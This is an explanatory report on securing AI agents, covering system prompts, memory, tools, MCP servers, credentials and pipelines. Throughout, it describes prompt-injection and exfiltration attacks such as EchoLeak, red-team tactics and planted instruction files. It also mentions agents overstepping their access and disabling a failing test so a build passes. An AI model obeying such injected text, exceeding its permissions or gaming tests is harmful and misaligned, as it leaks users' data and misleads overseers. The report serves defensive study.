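# Securing an AI agent's whole operating chain: system prompts, memory, tools, MCP servers, credentials and CI/CD pipelines

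## What an AI agent consists of and how a task runs through it

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can call tools and act on the results. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to use, an agent can read files, query databases, send messages and change code. Users often give it a whole task and come back when it is finished. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools.

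The second half of that definition matters at least as much for security as the first. An agent depends on standing instructions, notes from earlier sessions, tools that other companies run, credentials (the keys and tokens that open accounts) and a network. In software work, it often also depends on a CI/CD pipeline, the automated system that builds, tests and releases a program whenever its code changes. Together these make up the operating chain, which is everything that shapes the agent's actions or carries them out.

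A fault in any link can end in a harmful action. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, argued in its reply to NIST that a model that follows a planted instruction can do little damage inside a tight sandbox, an isolated environment with few files and connections, but a great deal if it has broad file access and a store of credentials. The argument holds even though a model developer has an obvious interest in moving attention from the model to its surroundings, because the permissions behind a tool call determine what the call can affect.

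### The agent loop

Engineers call the software around the model the harness. In Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, the harness is the layer that provides the tools and manages the context the model sees. One turn of the loop runs like this:

1. The harness assembles the model's input: the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's request, any instruction files and memory, descriptions of the available tools, and a record of the run so far.
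2. The model proposes an action, usually a tool call, which is a structured request such as opening a file or posting a comment.
3. The harness carries out the call, in some products after checking it against permission rules or asking the user.
4. The result goes back into the input, and the model runs again.

The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or someone interrupts it. A question about a program may take a turn or two, while a bug fix can take dozens as the agent looks for the fault, changes a line, runs the tests and works out why they still fail.

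The model only produces text. Ordinary code turns some of that text into actions on files and servers, so a fixed rule could stop any action before it runs. Input is harder to control because an operator's rule, a user's request and a stranger's text on a web page all reach the model as parts of one input. Anthropic concedes that an agent cannot reliably tell legitimate tool output from instructions hidden inside it.

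### A bug-fixing agent

A company that publishes a program and lets anyone report bugs in it might run an agent to fix them. The agent reads each new public report, checks its memory for similar cases, looks up related issues in the company's issue tracker, edits the code and starts a build. It reaches the tracker through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. MCP is an open standard that lets agents discover and call tools offered by separate servers. To edit the code, the agent uses a repository token, a string of characters that gives whoever presents it access to the stored code.

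| Step | What enters the input | Who can write it | Authority in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The run starts | System prompt, instruction file, the user's request | The operator; anyone who can change the repository; the user | None yet |
| The agent reads a bug report | The report's text | Anyone on the internet | Read access to public reports |
| It consults its memory | Notes from earlier runs | The agent, drawing on whatever it read then | Access to the memory store |
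| It queries the tracker | Tool descriptions and the issues that match | The MCP server's operator; the authors of those issues | The server's access to the tracker, private issues included |
| It edits the code | Source files and test output | The project's contributors and the authors of outside libraries | The repository token, with write access |
| It triggers a build | Build logs | Whoever wrote the code and scripts that the build runs | The pipeline's own credentials |

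Even the first row is less safe than it looks. Coding agents load instruction files automatically, often from several places. Teaching material from the University of Virginia lists global, project and personal files for Claude Code, as well as notes that Claude writes for itself. The project file is stored in the repository, so anyone whose change the project accepts can alter the agent's instructions. Only the agent writes to its memory, but it can copy a sentence from a bug report into a note, which months later can be mistaken for the agent's own finding.

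An agent's authority grows as the run goes on. It needs almost none to read a public report, but by the last step it can trigger a process that holds keys the agent never sees, perhaps those the company uses to sign and publish its releases. Counting only the agent's own credentials therefore understates what it can cause.

The remaining links add no text to the model's input. Administrators issue the credentials, configure the sandbox and decide which network connections the agent may open, while the makers of the model and the harness supply the underlying software. An intruder who gained any of these people's access could change what the agent can reach without adding any text to that input.

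### The same run in symbols

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give the loop a compact form. At step t the agent draws its next action from the model:

aₜ ∼ f(· | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ)

Here aₜ is the action, either a tool call with its arguments or a message to the user, and f is the language model. The model assigns a probability to each possible action. The dot stands for those possible actions, and ∼ means that aₜ is drawn from them according to their probabilities, so the same input can lead to different actions on different runs. The probabilities depend on the terms to the right of the bar, where p is the user's prompt and Mₜ is the memory at step t, which persists across tasks and sessions. Siu and colleagues count the system prompt as part of memory, along with user preferences and summaries of past conversations. Anyone securing an agent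 needs to distinguish the system prompt from the rest of memory, because an operator writes the system prompt and the agent itself may write the rest.

Trₜ₋₁ is the trajectory up to the previous step, a sequence of pairs:

Trₜ₋₁ = ⟨(a₁, obs₁), …, (aₜ₋₁, obsₜ₋₁)⟩

Each pair consists of an action and its observation, which is whatever the action returned. For the bug-fixing agent, a₁ fetches the new report and obs₁ is the report's text. A later action queries the tracker, and its observation is the list of matching issues.

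A second equation covers what an action does to the world:

(Eₜ, obsₜ) = h(Eₜ₋₁, aₜ)

E is the state of the environment, which for this agent includes the repository, the tracker and the build server. The function h takes the old state and the action and returns a new state and an observation. The same inputs can produce different results. The new pair (aₜ, obsₜ) then joins the trajectory, and the next step begins.

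The trajectory thus records what the agent did and saw, but the operating chain includes more than that. The system prompt and memory enter through M. Tools, MCP servers and the pipeline belong to E and h. Credentials appear in neither equation; Siu and colleagues put permissions in a separate graph, G, whose arrows show which sources may access or influence which others. Two runs can therefore have identical trajectories even if one agent holds a token for a single repository and the other holds a token for all of the company's repositories.

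The defences can also be sorted by which symbols they change. Training changes f, and filters change the terms to the right of the bar. Sandboxes, permissions and limits on outgoing connections change h and G. These apply whichever action the model samples, but they cannot stop a harmful action that the permissions allow.

### Three sources of harm

The bug-fixing agent can do damage if an outsider plants text, an attacker has compromised a supplier, or the agent does something nobody asked for.

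Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, and it is indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads. A stranger might file a bug report containing a sentence that tells the agent to copy a private issue into a public comment. The presence of an instruction does not by itself make an attack, though. An online recipe also contains instructions from a stranger, and a user who asks an agent to follow the recipe wants it to obey them. Siu and colleagues therefore set two conditions for indirect prompt injection:

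- the instruction behind the action comes from a source outside S_auth, the set of sources whose identity the system has verified;
- Hₐ(aₜ, Trₜ₋₁, o₀) = 0, where o₀ is the objective in the user's prompt and Hₐ is a judgment that gives 1 if the action serves that objective and 0 if it does not.

If someone reports that the program crashes after two clicks on "save", the agent may well try clicking twice, which meets only the first condition. A request for the private issue meets both conditions. In direct prompt injection, a verified user makes a request that conflicts with the operator's instructions. For example, a customer might tell a service agent to ignore its instructions and reveal how the company sets prices.

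Siu and colleagues present Hₐ as a definition rather than a detection method. It is an ideal that real systems can only approximate, and they call tracing an action back to the text that caused it an open problem. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) shows why injections are hard to distinguish from legitimate changes to a task. An agent summarising one issue may discover that it depends on a second and decide to summarise both. Outside text has changed the agent's task, as it would in an injection, but the user welcomes the change. The two cases differ in where the text came from and how far it changed the task.

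With a compromised supplier, the attacker controls a component that the company chose to install. NIST's request lists models with planted backdoors and models that an attacker has corrupted through their training data. Anthropic adds tools, because a compromised tool both runs code and returns text into the model's input. The operator of a remotely hosted tool can change its behaviour after a customer has approved it, whereas a locally installed tool stays at a version the customer can inspect. Checking the agent's requests may not reveal the tampering. In an example from Siu and colleagues, a shopping agent places a proper order, but the tampered tool sends the goods to the attacker's address and returns a false confirmation.

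An agent can cause harm without an attacker. Anthropic describes a user who tells an agent to delete emails from last month and from a certain person. The user means emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every email that meets either. Another agent, which has no access to email, finds it can pass on a message by editing a calendar invitation. A third has no access to the personnel system but works out salaries from budget documents and offer letters. The bug-fixing agent might disable a failing test to make the build succeed.

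Anthropic says NIST's published frameworks don't cover such cases, because they define an incident as something that happens "without lawful authority" and these agents used only access that someone had granted. The criticism is fair for the frameworks but less fair for the January request, which lists the risk that an uncompromised model threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability. The salary example still fits that description poorly, because the agent read only documents it was allowed to read. A filter that searches for hostile text would find none in any of these cases.

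### Principles that predate agents

Limits on what an agent can reach help against all of this because they work regardless of why the agent went wrong. Computer security has had rules for such limits for half a century. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement among respondents to NIST that the established principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

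Least privilege and complete mediation come from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. Least privilege means that a program or person gets only the access its job requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, so it applies even when there is no attacker. Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted systems that remember the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. For the bug-fixing agent, least privilege suggests a token that covers only one repository. Complete mediation means that the tracker, the repository and the pipeline check every request, even after approving earlier ones in the same run.

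A program becomes a confused deputy when someone gets it to use its legitimate authority for something they have no authority to do themselves. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and also the company's billing file. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the compiler overwrote the bills. Hardy attributes the failure to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's command, and no way to keep them apart. He found no fault in the code that wrote the output. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants access to it, so that users can pass on only the access they have.

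The bug-fixing agent is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It holds the company's tokens while it works on strangers' requests, so someone who files a bug report but has no right to see private issues may get the agent to fetch them. Siu and colleagues use "confused deputy" more narrowly, for cases where a verified user lacks a permission that the agent has, and would class the stranger's report as indirect prompt injection. Hardy's sense covers both cases, as does the definition in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from six government agencies.

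Zero trust applies similar thinking to networks. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) compares the older approach to an airport, where everyone who passes one checkpoint is then trusted throughout the boarding area. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each resource. Designers assume that an attacker is already inside the network. A request is not trusted more because it comes from a company machine, and permission to use one resource does not give access to another. A build server designed this way would not accept a job from an agent merely because the agent is on the same network.

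All these rules are harder to apply to agents. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent has only a task in ordinary language. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service, saying that the work is done. Under least privilege, the agent could only open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the permissions have to change while the agent's input already contains text from strangers. Clearing the input first is secure but discards what the agent has learned.

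Complete mediation requires deciding where to check an agent's actions. Many browser agents act through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks cannot distinguish posting a comment from deleting something. Christodorescu and colleagues point to ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that instead checks the resulting web requests, which show what each action does. They would not leave the checking to a language model, because a monitor that refuses 99% of unauthorised requests still allows 1%, and an attacker can look for those.

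## Why filtering prompts cannot secure an agent on its own

NVIDIA's AI Red Team attacks systems to find their weaknesses. Its review, *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, reports that the safeguard the team meets most often is a system prompt that tells the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes backed by a second model that checks inputs or outputs. These measures are quick to add and stop many attacks, but they only make an attack less likely to succeed, and an attacker can usually try again.

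### Three defences that work on text

The simplest defence is an instruction in the system prompt, such as one telling the agent never to reveal private issues. More elaborate defences try to keep the model's attention on the right text. Spotlighting marks off trusted text with special delimiters, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material. These defences change only the model's input, so they make harmful actions less likely but cannot rule them out.

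A classifier is a separate, usually small model that scores text for signs of attack. Developers train it on known injections and harmless text, and the operator chooses the score above which to block text. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate text. Bug reports make the threshold hard to choose because a good one is full of instructions, such as to install a certain version, open a file or click "save" twice.

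An operator can also have a second language model judge each action before the harness carries it out. This judge can weigh more context than a small classifier. However, NVIDIA found that judges tend to approve routine developer commands, such as running tests or installing a library, because real work requires them. If an attacker controls the library, the approved command runs the attacker's code.

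In each case a model estimates what some text means or what an action will lead to. Database programmers faced a related problem, in which text typed into a form could run as a command, and strict checks on the structure of the input helped. Reddy and Gujral (2025) argue in *EchoLeak* that such checks cannot work reliably for an agent, because natural language has no fixed structure to check.

### How small failure rates add up

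Suppose that each attack gets past a filter with probability p, and that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 1% and k = 100, this comes to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker has an even chance of at least one success after roughly 0.69/p attempts, which is 69 attempts at 1% and 693 at 0.1%. If a filter is ten times better, the attacker therefore needs ten times as many attempts. That may be enough where each attempt is expensive or risks exposure, but it gives little protection to an agent that reads public bug reports, because anyone can file them for free and a program can write hundreds of them.

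Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be badly wrong. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a security firm. Against Anthropic's model, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and a hundred attempts 63%. If attempts were independent, the rates would be about 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The most likely reason for the gap is that targets differ in difficulty. For example, suppose each attempt succeeds 2% of the time in half of all scenarios and never in the other half. The average success rate is 1%, which the formula would turn into a 63% chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts. The actual chance for a randomly chosen scenario is 43%.

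Attack attempts also depend on one another in ways that favour the attacker. Attackers learn from refusals, so later attempts may be better than earlier ones. An attacker who finds a text that works against one company's agent may also be able to reuse it against other companies' agents built on the same model. A failure rate measured on a fixed list of attacks can therefore be far too low.

### Attackers who adapt

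*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks designed for each one. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Some of the defences target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get round the developer's rules, and the others target prompt injection. The automated attacks repeatedly proposed a text, scored the result and used the score to improve the next proposal. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition.

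| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Success of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting; prompt sandwiching | Adds markers or repeats the user's request | Above 95% for both |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector; PromptGuard; Model Armor | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
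| MELON | Runs the model a second time without the user's request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knows the design |

The benchmark's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a rate of 2%. Many of the texts that got past the classifiers looked like ordinary office notes about company policy, so a classifier could not flag them without also flagging a good deal of harmless text.

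Adding a second filter helps less than expected because filters trained in similar ways on similar examples tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1%. Nasr and colleagues bypassed even several filters used together.

These percentages are for a well-equipped attacker. The automated attack had plenty of computing power and, against the classifiers, could see the confidence score after each try, which an outsider attacking a commercial product often cannot. Nasr and colleagues also tested different defences in different ways, so the rates can't be used to rank them. Even so, people with limited feedback succeeded in every case. In a selected set of scenarios, the human participants together broke all of them, while the automated search broke 69%.

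A larger competition, run by Gray Swan with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers, tested the models themselves. Participants planted text in an email, file or web page that an agent was about to read. An attack generally counted as successful only if it made the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no trace of it in the final answer to the user. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped to analyse the results. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 people against 13 models, with at least one successful attack against every model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

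Of roughly 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the choice of model matters. Capability did not explain the difference, since the correlation between success rates and scores on a hard science test was weak and could have arisen by chance. Successes grew roughly in line with attempts throughout, so even the more robust models kept failing as long as people kept trying.

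The 0.5% success rate is also an average over scenarios that varied considerably. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios. If participants had spread them evenly over equally difficult scenarios, at least one attack would have succeeded in about 80% of the scenarios. Attacks succeeded in only 13 (35%). An operator whose agent resembles one of those 13 faces a higher risk than the average.

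Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded on one model and tried them on others. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time, while those that had broken the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. An attacker who does not know which model a company uses therefore has good reason to practise on the one that is hardest to break. One family of 63 nearly identical texts worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, which points to a weakness in how models learn to follow instructions rather than a defect in any one product.

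Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for. A real attacker would have to find this out or guess it. But a real attacker might also get several turns, and a busy agent can read thousands of outside texts in a day.

### Results for newer models

The models in that competition date from 2025, and later ones resist better in some settings. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model worked through a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. The rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with added safeguards. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reported that 7.03% of single adaptive attempts succeeded in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards.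 A good result for one kind of work may therefore not carry over to another, or to the next model.

The strongest evidence for the opposite view comes from Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In Gray Swan's general test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

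That is real progress, but finding no failures in 129 scenarios does not rule them out. If 2.3% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would contain none of them about one time in twenty. Attackers also look for the cases that testers left out, rather than choosing at random.

Claude Code has a mode in which an automatic safety check replaces the questions it would otherwise ask the user. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) recounts that Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test this mode in 72 scenarios, ten times each, and that the firm recorded an attack success rate of 0.00%. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then built an attack that succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of tries. His web page put an obstacle in the agent's way, and the agent ran his code while making a reasonable attempt to get round it.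 A filter that looks for hostile instructions would have missed the attack, because the page never told the agent to do anything harmful.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built around long office tasks, also reports successful attacks against leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells AI security services and so benefits from such findings, but its results agree with those of Rehberger and the competition.

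### A rule in the prompt and a missing tool

In all the attacks so far, the model had tools that could do harm and had to decide whether to use them. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compares leaving that decision to the model with taking the tools away. Uppala wrote 200 tasks that tempt an agent to use a tool outside its role. In one, someone claims to be the chief financial officer and tells an analytics agent to override the access controls and issue a refund. Uppala showed each model between 71 and 182 tools, only some of which its role permitted.

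Uppala ran every task three ways: with no guidance, with a system prompt that listed the permitted tools and forbade all others, and with a proxy that removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model saw it. The proxy is a program that relays requests between the agent and its MCP servers.

| Model | No guidance | Rule in the prompt | Tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
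| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The percentages show how often the model chose a forbidden tool, as a share of tasks. The same rule nearly stopped Llama from choosing forbidden tools but did little for Qwen, so an operator cannot tell from a rule's wording how well it will work. Claims of authority were especially effective against Haiku, succeeding in 96% of such tasks without guidance and 22% with the rule.

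The rates probably overstate the danger, because Uppala required the model to call a tool every time, so it could not decline. In a further experiment, he let the models choose whether to call a tool and gave them 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With the rule in its prompt, Haiku called no tool in 99% of these cases, but it also completed only 19.3% of the tasks it was allowed to do. Uppala tested one wording of the rule on three models, two of them small and the third far from the largest of its generation. His results are good evidence that models still make some forbidden calls despite a prompt rule, and that the rate varies by model, but weaker evidence of how high that rate is in practice.

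The zero is a different kind of result because it follows from the design, as Uppala says. A model cannot pick a tool that is not on its list, and the proxy checks every call a second time in case the model invents a tool's name or copies one from an outside text. Any model would score zero on any number of tasks. Running the 200 tasks could at most have exposed a bug in the proxy or a mislabeled tool.

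The guarantee covers only tools outside the agent's role. A payments agent that may issue refunds can still refund the wrong person. The bug-fixing agent needs to read issues and post comments, and those two permissions are enough to copy a private issue into a public comment. The proxy also depends on a trustworthy service to confirm the agent's identity and on an untampered list of tools. Uppala does not cover agents that hand work to other agents with wider permissions.

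Removing tools also changes how well an agent does its permitted work. Compared with the prompt rule, the proxy raised Llama's success on permitted tasks from 77.9% to 82.1%, lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%, and barely changed Haiku's. The proxy refused no permitted calls, so the difference comes from how each model responded to a different list of tools.

### EchoLeak

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails and documents, shows a filter failing in a widely used product. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that a single email from an outsider could cause Copilot to send internal data to the outsider's server. The attack worked if the recipient later asked Copilot a question and Copilot drew on the email to answer it. The recipient did not have to click on anything. The outsider could obtain anything that Copilot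 could read on the recipient's behalf.

Microsoft had put several protections in the way, and Reddy and Gujral describe how each of them failed:

- The classifier for prompt injection let the email through, because it read like an ordinary business request to a human colleague.
- A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers recognised one way of writing a link and missed another.
- A browser policy allowed content only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that would fetch content from anywhere.

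Only the classifier made a probabilistic judgment. The link filter and the browser policy were deterministic controls, written in ordinary code that applies regardless of what the model outputs. They failed too, because their rules were too loose. A control outside the model can still be wrong, but it is easier to repair, since an engineer can add the missing link format or take a domain off the list and then check the result. The classifier can't be fixed this way because nobody can list every way of phrasing a request.

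Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and reported no known use of it against customers. The company rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

Some of the remedies Reddy and Gujral propose still depend on the model. They suggest labelling outside text and telling the model to give it no authority. This is close to spotlighting, which Nasr and colleagues beat more than 95% of the time. Microsoft reportedly also added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's input in some contexts. Excluding these messages makes Copilot less useful, because some answers are in them, but it also prevents them from influencing the output.

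### What NVIDIA's red team found

EchoLeak is one flaw in one product. NVIDIA's review covers six months of work on agents that ranged from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time, most of them connected to a chat system. When the team managed to exploit an agent, it usually found some of the same four failures, whatever software the agent ran on:

- Anyone on the internal network could use the agent, even though it held another person's credentials.
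- The agent's tools let it run arbitrary code.
- Nothing limited its outgoing connections.
- Keys and tokens were readable in the place where the agent worked.

None of the four is about the wording of a prompt. The team also encountered many system prompts and judges, and reports that defences "in the same control plane as the LLM", meaning any safeguard that a language model itself enforces, were "routinely subverted". Often the team only had to claim to be an administrator or say that the request was part of debugging. In other cases it led the agent on gradually over a long conversation, or asked for a normal-looking task with a harmful side effect.

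The review recommends these controls, in rough order of importance:

1. Let only specific, authenticated users interact with the agent.
2. Run commands only in a hardened sandbox that the agent cannot reconfigure.
3. Block outgoing connections except to the destinations that the task needs.
4. Keep secrets out of the agent's reach, and issue short-lived tokens where possible.
5. Install software packages only from vetted sources.
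6. Give the agent only the tools that its job requires.
7. Limit its lasting storage in the same way.
8. Use recent, capable models, particularly as judges.

NVIDIA gives no success rates and does not say how many agents it assessed or how many it failed to break, so its ranking reflects the judgment of experienced attackers rather than measured results. NVIDIA also makes OpenShell, one of the sandboxes it recommends. Still, the team's account of what slowed it down supports the ranking. Agents that did not respond to unauthorised users were much harder to test. Tight egress controls (limits on outgoing connections) forced the team to do everything through the agent itself, which was slower and less reliable.

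No single control was enough, either. On some agents, limits on outgoing connections stopped the team from sending data out over the network. The team instead persuaded those agents to reveal their secrets in the chat, which worked because the agents could still read them.

### What filters are good for

The best argument for keeping filters comes from the same account. NVIDIA's testers lost time working around output filters and restarting sessions after an agent began to refuse. The review also says that the most capable models are harder to manipulate, though nearly all of them can be manipulated with enough time and expertise.

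Anthropic measured the gain by testing its browser extension against an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. New safeguards cut the success rate from 8.0% to 1.4% for Opus 4.5, and from 13.8% to 1.9% for Sonnet 4.5. If attempts were independent, an attacker targeting Opus 4.5 would need about 49 attempts for an even chance of success, up from about 8. A sixfold improvement is useful against the many attackers who send the same crude text to thousands of targets and move on. Nasr and colleagues, who broke every detector they tried, likewise call detectors "useful—but limited", noting that they are easy to install and block unsophisticated attacks.

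However, a filter is a poor last line of defence. If the bug-fixing agent's token can read private issues and only a filter protects them, an attacker who can try a few hundred times without penalty has a fair chance of getting past it.

Guidance from staff at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, gives filters a limited role. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* quotes its rule that "the model is never the control". The guidance uses content filters to remove personal data from what an agent sends out, but relies on a policy engine outside the model to decide whether an action may go ahead. The engine checks each tool call and refuses whatever the rules do not allow.

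## System prompts, instruction files and memory

A policy engine can block a tool call, but it does not control what the model reads before proposing one. An agent begins each session with stored text from the operator's system prompt, instruction files and the agent's own notes. Vendors document these as separate features, but the harness handles all three the same way. It fetches the text from a known location, adds it to the model's input and treats it as more trustworthy than a web page because of where it was stored. Anyone who can write to that location can therefore add text that receives the same trust.

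### What an agent loads at the start

A coding agent's input has roughly this order of authority, from highest to lowest:

| Text | Rank | Who or what can change it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Above the user | The operator, and anyone who can edit the deployment's settings |
| The user's request | Above instruction files | The user |
| Personal instruction file | An instruction that applies to all of the user's projects | The user, and any program running under the user's account |
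| Project instruction file | An instruction that applies to one project or folder | Contributors whose changes the project accepts, and any program that can write to the folder |
| Memory | Varies: some harnesses load it as guidance, others return it as a search result | The agent, which may be repeating something it read |
| Tool results, including web pages and opened files | Lowest | Often anyone |

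Tool descriptions also enter the input. They come from whoever runs the tool's server, so an operator should treat them as untrusted text.

AGENTS.md is a shared format for instruction files that Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), Cursor and others read. Under its rules, as the blog KernelTalks explains, the file nearest to the code being edited takes precedence, and anything the user types into the chat overrides every file. But the format can't enforce this order, and agent makers implement the rules differently.

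Users may not know which files an agent has loaded. Claude Code reads its own format, CLAUDE.md, and since September 2026 it reads AGENTS.md where no CLAUDE.md is present. According to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), Claude Code looks in the folder where the session starts and in every folder above it. Someone who opens the agent in a project can therefore load instructions from a parent folder they have forgotten about.

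Google Cloud sorts the files that coding agents trust into those that execute, instruct, connect and extend. A file in one group can easily affect files in another, because an agent can follow an instruction by editing a settings file that runs a program or connects a new server.

### The instruction hierarchy

Model developers train models to rank the parts of their input, a scheme known as the instruction hierarchy. The harness labels each part by its source. When two parts conflict, the model should follow the system prompt over the user and the user over tool output. A lower-ranking instruction can still be legitimate if it doesn't conflict with a higher-ranking one.

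Training does not make the ranking reliable. The texts that broke every model in the Gray Swan competition all had the lowest rank.

In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Wu (2026) tested how agents handle misleading text that has a higher rank. Wu built 40 Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project, and followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and in 17 of those the project's own tests failed.

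Wu's explanation is that the model receives the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. This is plausible but remains an inference, because the experiment compared runs with and without one added sentence in the user's personal instruction file. That sentence gave the existing code precedence. Adding it raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%, and all the projects' tests then passed.

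That is an easy fix for a user, but it also shows how much influence one stored sentence can have. These were harmless questions of coding style, and a model would presumably resist a dangerous instruction more often. Still, an attacker who can write to an instruction file does not have to overcome the hierarchy, because it favours the planted text. Claude Code's behaviour also suggests that an agent can notice something odd in such a file and carry on anyway.

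### Why a system prompt should hold no secrets

Operators should assume outsiders can learn what a system prompt contains. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, part of the security nonprofit's list of risks for language-model applications, advises treating the prompt as neither a secret nor a security control.

The model may repeat the system prompt when someone asks in the right way. Even if it never does, a patient user can work out most of the rules by watching what the agent refuses. Ordinary software can also leak the prompt. OSV's *PYSEC 2026 2741* (2026), a July advisory, reports that the server of Open WebUI, a program for running chat models, sent administrators' system prompts to every user who logged in. Training the model could not have prevented this, since the model played no part in the leak.

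According to OWASP, the real danger is what operators put into the prompt. In one of its examples, a bank chatbot's prompt includes a limit of $5,000 a day on customer transfers. Knowing the limit doesn't help a customer exceed it if the payment system checks every transfer. But if the limit exists only in the prompt, a customer who gets the model to ignore it can transfer more, even if the bank keeps the prompt secret.

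A password in a prompt is worse, because anyone who obtains it can use it without going through the agent. OWASP therefore recommends keeping credentials, user roles and permission rules out of the prompt, and checking permissions in deterministic code. If parts of a task need different levels of access, it suggests using several agents, each with only the access its part requires. The company with the bug-fixing agent could use one agent to read public reports and another, with no access to those reports, to start builds.

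OWASP also advises against relying on system prompts to control behaviour where another method exists. Many behaviours still depend on the prompt, since no fixed rule can check, for example, whether a reply to a frustrated user is polite. A reasonable standard is that publishing the whole prompt would not make the system easier to attack.

### Instruction files that outlast a session

Sharma (2026), in *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files*, found that the number of AGENTS.md instruction files in public GitHub repositories grew about 70-fold between August 2025 and November 2026. *Agent READMEs* (2025) examined 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories. Developers changed them often and in small steps, much as they change configuration code. Of these files, 62.3% covered how to build and run the program, but only 14.5% gave any security requirements.

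A file that an agent can both write and later load gives an attacker persistence, meaning influence that continues after the original attack ends. In the notation of Siu and colleagues, a write is an action that changes the environment E. When the next session starts, the harness copies the file from E into the model's input. Text that began as tool output, the lowest rank, then returns as an instruction, even if the attacker's web page or bug report has since disappeared.

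The planted text can also take effect in every new session, so a low success rate adds up as it does over repeated attacks, but without further effort from the attacker. At a 5% success rate per session, the chance of at least one success in 30 independent sessions is about 79%.

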